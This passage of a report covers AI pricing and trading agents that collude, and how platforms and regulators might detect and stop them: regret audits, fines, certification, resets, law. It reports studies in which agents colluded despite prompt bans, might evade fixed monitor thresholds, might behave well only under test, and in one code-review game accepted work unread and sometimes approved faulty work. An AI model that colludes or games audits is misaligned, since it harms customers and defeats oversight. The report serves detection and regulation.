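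Goldstein describes this as work in progress, and the result depends on the other traders in the model. Better-funded arbitrageurs would probably sell earlier and make the scheme less profitable. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor who looks only for prices that react too little to news could miss a more dangerous form of collusion.

### Objections and replies

Some critics object to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers themselves deny any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. By their definition, traders collude when they earn more than they would in competition, even though each could gain in the short run by trading more at the others' expense. Whether this behaviour is called collusion matters in court but doesn't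 change how much other investors lose.

A more serious objection is that the simulations have few agents and no new entrants. In the example, a third trader with the same information could order 300 shares, which would raise the price to $109. The newcomer would earn $900, and each colluding trader's profit would fall from $1,800 to $900. High profits should attract such competitors. Dou and colleagues reply that only a few hedge funds and trading firms can extract this kind of information. This is plausible for some specialised securities, but less so for a large company's shares, which many firms analyse.

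Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during American trading hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train their software in simulated markets first. But a firm that trains its agent alone would have to guess how its rivals' agents behave, and its agent may at first compete rather than collude with new opponents, as pricing agents did.

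Real markets also change, whereas asset values and noise in these simulations followed the same pattern throughout training. Agents would probably find it harder to learn punishment in a changing market. The learning errors might persist or even grow, since agents would have less time to correct them. When Colliard and colleagues changed the asset's volatility after training, their agents quickly raised prices if it increased but left them unchanged if it decreased, even though their costs had fallen.

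Goldstein argues that experiments with AI agents are quite credible evidence about real markets because, unlike people, the agents don't know whether they are in a laboratory. The same software may well behave the same way in the same conditions, but conditions on a real exchange differ from those in an experiment. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so they can't yet check the simulations against market records.

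### The data a supervisor would need

Public records of prices and trades aren't enough to test for this kind of collusion. A supervisor would need:

- Every order, change and cancellation, with its exact time and the account behind it, from all the exchanges where the security trades. Ordinary trade data leave out failed orders, as Aldridge notes, and an agent that holds back may leave few trades to study.
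- A register of which accounts use learning algorithms, who supplied them, and when each firm retrained or replaced its software.
- The forecasts on which the agents acted. Without them, an agent that holds back looks the same as one that knows little. Options close to expiry are a good place to start, because their final value soon becomes known, though this doesn't show how much of it a trader could have predicted.
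- A record of large orders that had nothing to do with news, such as a forced sale by a fund that needed cash. If agents punish suspicious prices, they should trade more aggressively on their own information after such an order, and about equally so after a large price move and a very large one.
- Each market maker's quotes, together with its gains and losses on individual trades. The supervisor could then check whether quotes rise quickly when costs go up but fail to come down afterwards. Human dealers may do this too, so it would help to compare learning agents with software that follows fixed rules.

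Learning errors are harder to find in trading records than punishment, because the agents do not react to one another. A supervisor would have to show that an agent could have earned more by ordering more or quoting a lower price. This would require access to the agent's estimates, or a copy of the software to test with different orders.

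## Detecting and stopping collusion

A shopping platform is better placed than a securities supervisor to investigate collusion, because it can see every price its sellers charge and usually every sale. But prices alone don't show whether sellers are colluding. The two headphone shops from the first section both charge $100 for headphones that cost them $60. Their agents may be colluding or may have missed a profitable price cut, or $100 may be an ordinary price in a market with only two sellers.

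### From a suspicious price to a finding

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, since any of them can end the investigation:

1. Estimate the competitive price. The platform needs the sellers' costs and an estimate of how sales respond to prices, which it can get from past price changes. The benchmark also depends on the number of sellers, their stock and, in auctions, the bidders' budgets, since budget pacing can look like collusion. A range is safer than a single figure. If the competitive price of the headphones lies between $75 and $85, a price of $100 deserves a closer look. If the range extends to $105, it doesn't.

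2. Rule out common costs and demand. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because they all know that demand is higher then. As Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, that isn't collusion. Changes that affect only one seller are more informative. If one shop starts paying $50 for the headphones instead of $60 and neither price moves, common costs can't explain why the prices stay together.

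3. Test the response to a price cut. As in the test suggested for petrol stations, the platform could pay for a discount on one shop's headphones in randomly chosen weeks and watch whether the other shop's agent punishes it.

4. Audit the algorithm or its records. This costs the most and usually requires the seller's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

Hartline and his co-authors see problems with the obvious kinds of audit. Reading source code requires expensive experts, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. Tests with simulated inputs cover only a small part of the situations an agent will meet, and a developer could design the agent to behave well only in tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

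An auditor learns more from what an LLM agent charged and sold than from its written reasoning. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that researchers steered DeepSeek-R1 agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another LLM that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the difference.

### An audit based on regret

Hartline and colleagues propose such an audit. It measures regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging a different price while its rivals' prices stayed the same. In the first section's example, two sellers with a cost of $6 both charge $10, share 100 buyers and earn $200 each. Either could have earned $300 by charging $9, so each has a regret of $100 per round.

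This calculation can expose collusion because it leaves out retaliation in later rounds. A colluding seller keeps its price high only because a cut would cost it money later, so when the auditor ignores later rounds, the seller appears to give up $100 in every round. A competing seller charges nearly the best price for the current round, so its regret approaches zero as it learns.

The auditor also has to know how much the seller would have sold at $9, so the agent has to charge $9 occasionally. Suppose it chooses $9 at random in 5% of rounds and records that probability. In each of these rounds it sells 100 units, which the auditor divides by 0.05 to get 2,000. The auditor counts every other round as zero, so the average over all rounds is 100, the correct figure. Hartline and colleagues show that developers can adapt any good pricing algorithm to keep such records with little loss of profit.

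The auditor has to examine each price separately. In an example from the paper, with its numbers multiplied by 100, customers value each of two products at between $0 and $100, and the sellers have costs of $10 and $20. Competitive prices would be about $50 and $55. The low-cost seller can recognise customers who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and charges everybody else $66, the same as its rival.

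| Low-cost seller's prices | Profit per 1,000 customers |
|---|---|
| $30 for low-value customers, $66 for others | $17,800 |
| $52 for everyone, the best single price | $17,700 |
| $30 for low-value customers, $60 for others | $19,100 |

An auditor who compared the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned would find nothing wrong. But the seller would have earned about $1,300 more by charging $60 whenever it charged $66. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the single-price comparison can miss high prices even when neither seller has special information about its customers.

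### What a seller can hide from the audit

A seller can pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs than it does. In the two-seller example, the regret of a seller with cost c is 100 × (9 − c) − 50 × (10 − c), or 400 − 50c. It is $100 at the true cost of $6, $50 at $7 and zero at $8. An auditor who knows only that the cost lies between $5 and $8.50 has to pass the seller, because $10 would be a reasonable price for a seller with a cost of $8. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem with Q-learning agents that had settled on high prices. The agents' measured regret was high when the auditor knew their costs precisely, and low when the permitted range extended far above those costs.

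A seller can also ignore information that would have led it to charge less. A failed audit doesn't prove collusion, because an agent that has learned badly also has high regret. The result applies to one period of trading, so an agent that passes in one market may still collude in another.

The amount of data required is a more practical obstacle. Suppose the auditor in the two-price example accepts a regret of up to 50 cents per potential buyer and wants 95% confidence. By the formula in the 2024 paper, the margin of error falls to 50 cents only after about 7 million rounds, or nearly 14 years at one price a minute. The auditor adds this margin to the estimated regret, so even a perfectly competitive seller could not pass sooner.

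The formula covers the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues list tests that need less data as a goal for future work. The 2025 version no longer requires an agent to try every possible price. For now, a large platform could use estimated regret to decide which sellers to investigate, but it shouldn't treat the estimate as conclusive.

### Rewarding sellers that cut their prices

A platform can make collusion less attractive without first proving it. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules under which a platform shows sellers to more buyers if they cut their prices.

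The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest offers. A 2020 version of the paper proves that this helps buyers if sellers compete, even if the platform hides up to 63% of the products, because sellers cut their prices to cost in order to be shown. If sellers collude successfully, they lower prices only slightly, and buyers lose more from the smaller choice than they gain from the lower prices.

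A second rule also rewards past price cuts. The platform shows buyers only one seller, which keeps its place as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This makes it hard for rivals to punish a seller that cuts its price.

Suppose the two sellers with a cost of $6 both charge $10, and the platform picks one of them at random each round to serve all 100 buyers. Each earns $200 per round on average. If a rival must undercut the current seller by more than $8 to replace it, a seller can cut its price to $9.99, win the place, and then charge $8 from the next round on, because a rival would have to charge less than $0 to replace it. The seller earns $399 in the first round and $200 in every later round, which is more than it would earn by colluding, however much it values future profits. Both sellers can do this, so they can't sustain the $10 price.

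But a margin that large would also protect the seller from a rival that could make the product for $3. Johnson and colleagues raise this concern about an even simpler rule, under which the cheapest seller at the start keeps all the buyers as long as it never raises its price. A smaller margin would make it easier for more efficient rivals to compete but give a weaker guarantee against collusion.

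In simulations of the rules with two Q-learning agents, showing every buyer only the cheaper product lowered prices by 7% when the products differed considerably and by 8% when they were more alike. Buyers' total benefit fell by 7% in the first case because they lost choice, but rose by 35% in the second. Across 10,000 combinations of the agents' learning settings, applying the rule to 70% of buyers helped buyers in only 13% of cases when the products were more distinct, compared with 83% when they were similar.

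The rule that rewards past price cuts worked better, sometimes raising buyers' benefit by more than 75%. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a platform may have to treat sellers unequally and take their past prices into account. Nobody appears to have tested these rules with LLM agents. A platform that earns a percentage of sales may also hesitate to lower prices, although the researchers found that its profit sometimes rose.

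### Data, messages and instructions

Hiding past prices from agents can stop collusion that relies on punishment, as it did with the Q-learning traders. But a shop can't easily hide its prices from rivals while showing them to customers, so this remedy suits sealed-bid auctions and private negotiations better than retail.

A platform can withhold information that customers don't need, such as rivals' costs, stock or planned prices. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one seller couldn't see the other's prices. They see this as support for the American case against RealPage, but the support is indirect because the experiment hid ordinary prices, while the case concerned landlords' confidential data.

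Blocking messages between agents removes the easiest way to form a cartel. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that Agrawal and colleagues reduced coordination in their double auctions by combining monitoring with restrictions on messages. This result doesn't show how much the restrictions achieved on their own. Message restrictions also can't prevent tacit collusion, which needs no messages.

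Telling agents not to collude takes almost no effort, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. The DeepSeek-R1 agents in the position paper on certification still tended to collude when their prompts told them not to. In an experiment on dividing a market, described below, a written ban reduced collusion with Grok-4 Fast but increased it with GPT-5 Mini. But Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 Mini did respond to such instructions when it set prices. The experiments used different games and wordings, so an owner should test an instruction on its own agent. The instruction may also help the owner show later that it didn't want the agent to collude.

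### Monitoring with fines

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with one backed by penalties. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The market had two firms that could both make the same two products, and each had lower costs for a different one. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product to the other.

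Lin and co-authors introduced this game in 2024. In their version, a unit costs a firm 40 or 50 to make, and a product's price is 100 minus half its total output. The Nash equilibrium and a perfect division of the market then look like this:

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper product | Its output of the other product | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 47 | 27 | 63 | 1,444 |
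| Firms divide the market | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the game with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with copies of one model and with two different models. With no rule against collusion, 50% of the 90 runs ended in what the researchers classed as severe collusion. A ban in the prompt reduced this to 44%, and monitoring with penalties reduced it to 5.6%. The penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models.

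The monitor was an ordinary program that checked for firms specialising in one product and for products dominated by one firm. It first issued a warning, then fined firms 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and it could also suspend them. Each firm's prompt stated whether the firm was under review or had been penalised, and how it could recover.

According to the researchers, a fine deters collusion only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the table, dividing the market earns a firm 356 more per round. A fine of 35% of 1,800 is 630, so it deters a firm only if the probability of being caught is at least 56%. With a fine of 75%, a probability of 26% is enough.

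The threat alone often wasn't enough, since the monitor issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. A more serious problem is that the researchers measured collusion by much the same signs that triggered the fines. In the example, each firm could make 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The price would still be 70, and each firm would earn 1,550, more than under competition. But production would be less specialised and less concentrated than in the Nash equilibrium, so the study's scale would record no collusion.

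The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to evade fixed thresholds. Total profits were 16% lower with penalties than without any rule, but fines may account for part of this, and the main results don't include prices. The experiment is good evidence that LLM agents respond to penalties, but not that customers paid less. A platform that copied the system should also monitor prices and total output, and check for shared cost changes before fining anyone.

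### Certification before deployment

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that owners should have to show that a reasoning agent behaves competitively in representative situations before it may set prices or make other market decisions. The paper recommends assuming that such agents will collude until tests show otherwise. It reports early evidence that developers can steer them towards competitive prices, but says a full certification procedure still has to be developed.

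The paper responds to the objection that simple pricing games exaggerate collusion because real markets have changing demand, costs that differ between sellers, and new competitors. It argues that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons, so simple games probably understate the risk. This conclusion is too strong, because limited stock, unequal patience and adding a fifth seller all weakened collusion in earlier experiments, and nobody knows which features dominate in a particular market.

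Another objection is that machines should be allowed to respond to one another's prices because people legally can. The paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult and courts find it hard to prove, not because it is harmless. The reason for tolerance therefore disappears if agents make collusion easy.

Critics also consider certification premature. They expect randomised decisions, independently trained models or competition between AI suppliers to limit collusion. But according to the paper, small, freely available models colluded despite considerable randomness, and sellers have a strong incentive to buy the agent that earns them the most.

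The objections to simulated tests are harder to answer. A certification test can't include every situation an agent will meet, and an agent might behave differently if it recognises the test. The certificate could also become outdated quickly. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, changing a few sentences in a prompt changed prices, so a certificate would have to cover the model together with its prompt, memory and data, and the owner would have to repeat the test after every important update. Repeated testing may be reasonable for a large airline but not for a shop that sells headphones.

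### Replacing a single offender

An operator that catches a colluding agent may want to replace it and change nothing else. Cahyono tested this in a code-review game, not a market. Two agents reviewed each other's work and could accept it only after reading the other agent's complete log. The logs were too long to send, so the agents were only allowed to reject the work. They usually earned more by accepting it, and pairs that began to do so regularly counted as colluding.

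Cahyono saved 45 of these pairs, 15 for each of three models, and continued each from the same point under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
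| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Collusion continued after the reward stopped, as long as both agents kept their memories. Replacing one agent at that point ended the pair's collusion because the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion often returned after a replacement, even when the newcomer was a different model. Deleting only part of the agents' memories, such as past messages or private notes, left some collusion in eight of nine cases.

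The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause of the collusion, which Cahyono did by allowing complete logs to be sent. Agents that had been colluding then read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

In a market, the reward for colluding is higher profit, which nobody can simply switch off, so the relevant rows are those in which the reward continues. They suggest that replacing one seller's agent may do little if the others keep their habits. Resetting every agent, including its notes and message history, should work better but may only delay collusion, because Fish and colleagues' agents started with no history and still reached high prices. An operator should combine a reset with a change that makes competing more profitable, such as showing sellers to more buyers when they cut prices.

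The comparison with markets is loose because Cahyono's agents broke a rule that prevented them from doing their job, whereas colluding sellers take money from customers. Cahyono also tried two market games, but neither worked as a test because even fresh agents didn't tend to compete.

### What the law covers in December 2026

American federal law prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices, but not high prices as such. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff has to show a contract, combination or conspiracy. Hartline and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court described tacit collusion in *Brooke Group* (1993) as "not in itself unlawful", and that a later decision about text-message prices confirmed that it doesn't violate the Act on its own. Courts may infer an agreement from parallel prices only with further evidence that the firms didn't act independently.

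Part of the reason is that courts lack a workable remedy. In a 1988 decision, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices. No court is obliged to use a regret-based audit, but such an audit comes close to imposing that requirement because it compares a seller's price with the best response to its rivals' current prices.

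The result depends on how the agents reached the high price:

- If agents agree on a price by email, the messages are evidence of an agreement, and the position paper on certification expects existing law to cover them.
- If a software supplier gives competing sellers an algorithm that it knows will produce collusive prices, that is illegal by current standards, according to Hartline and colleagues.
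- If two shops' agents learn separately to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to prove. This is the case that existing law can hardly reach.

In the RealPage case, the Department of Justice alleged that landlords used shared software to align their rents, so the case did not involve independent algorithms. Under the proposed settlement, the software may not use competitors' non-public data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor checks compliance. The settlement applies to one company and sets no precedent on whether companies can break the law by using algorithms that share no data.

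States and cities have passed their own rules. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data. New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, is broader. It bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords, even if the data are public.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms in any industry that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressure others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff's initial complaint no longer has to include facts that rule out independent action. Two shops whose agents run on the same general-purpose model might count as using a common algorithm, but a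 plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or pressure.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition Act 1998 prohibits anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement. A firm may still adapt on its own to its rivals' prices. The papers on agentic AI that British regulators issued in 2026 may indicate what they will look at, but only legislation or the courts' interpretation of the Act could extend its prohibitions to independent agents.

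### New rules or better use of existing ones

Those who think existing law is enough can point to RealPage, where the government obtained substantial changes without a new statute. According to the position paper's account of this view, courts can also draw on economic evidence such as market structure and unusually stable prices. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't always require an agreement. The Commission has used it against Amazon over an algorithm that allegedly raised prices when rivals were likely to follow.

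Broad new rules could also do harm. Hartline, Wang and Zhang object that a complete ban on pricing algorithms would also block those that increase competition. The evidence that independent LLM agents collude still comes almost entirely from simulations.

The argument for new rules is that courts look for an agreement, but customers pay the same high price whether or not there is one. According to the position paper, judging firms only by their prices wouldn't solve this, because prices can be high for lawful reasons. A colluding agent may leave no message or plan that distinguishes it from a competing one, so authorities that wait for such evidence might never act, even if collusion became common.

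A fixed rule, such as a requirement to pass the regret-based audit, would be predictable, but a seller could pass by exaggerating its costs. Regulators could instead examine costs case by case, but that would be slow and expensive. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest combining the two approaches, with a standard audit for every seller and a closer look at costs where they are uncertain.

Existing law seems adequate for agents that make deals and for suppliers that pool confidential data, if authorities can obtain the records. It leaves a gap for agents that separately learn to keep prices high, but nobody yet knows how much this costs customers. A duty to keep records of prices, sales and software changes is therefore easier to justify now than a ban or compulsory certification. Such records would help authorities enforce current law and judge whether stricter rules are necessary.
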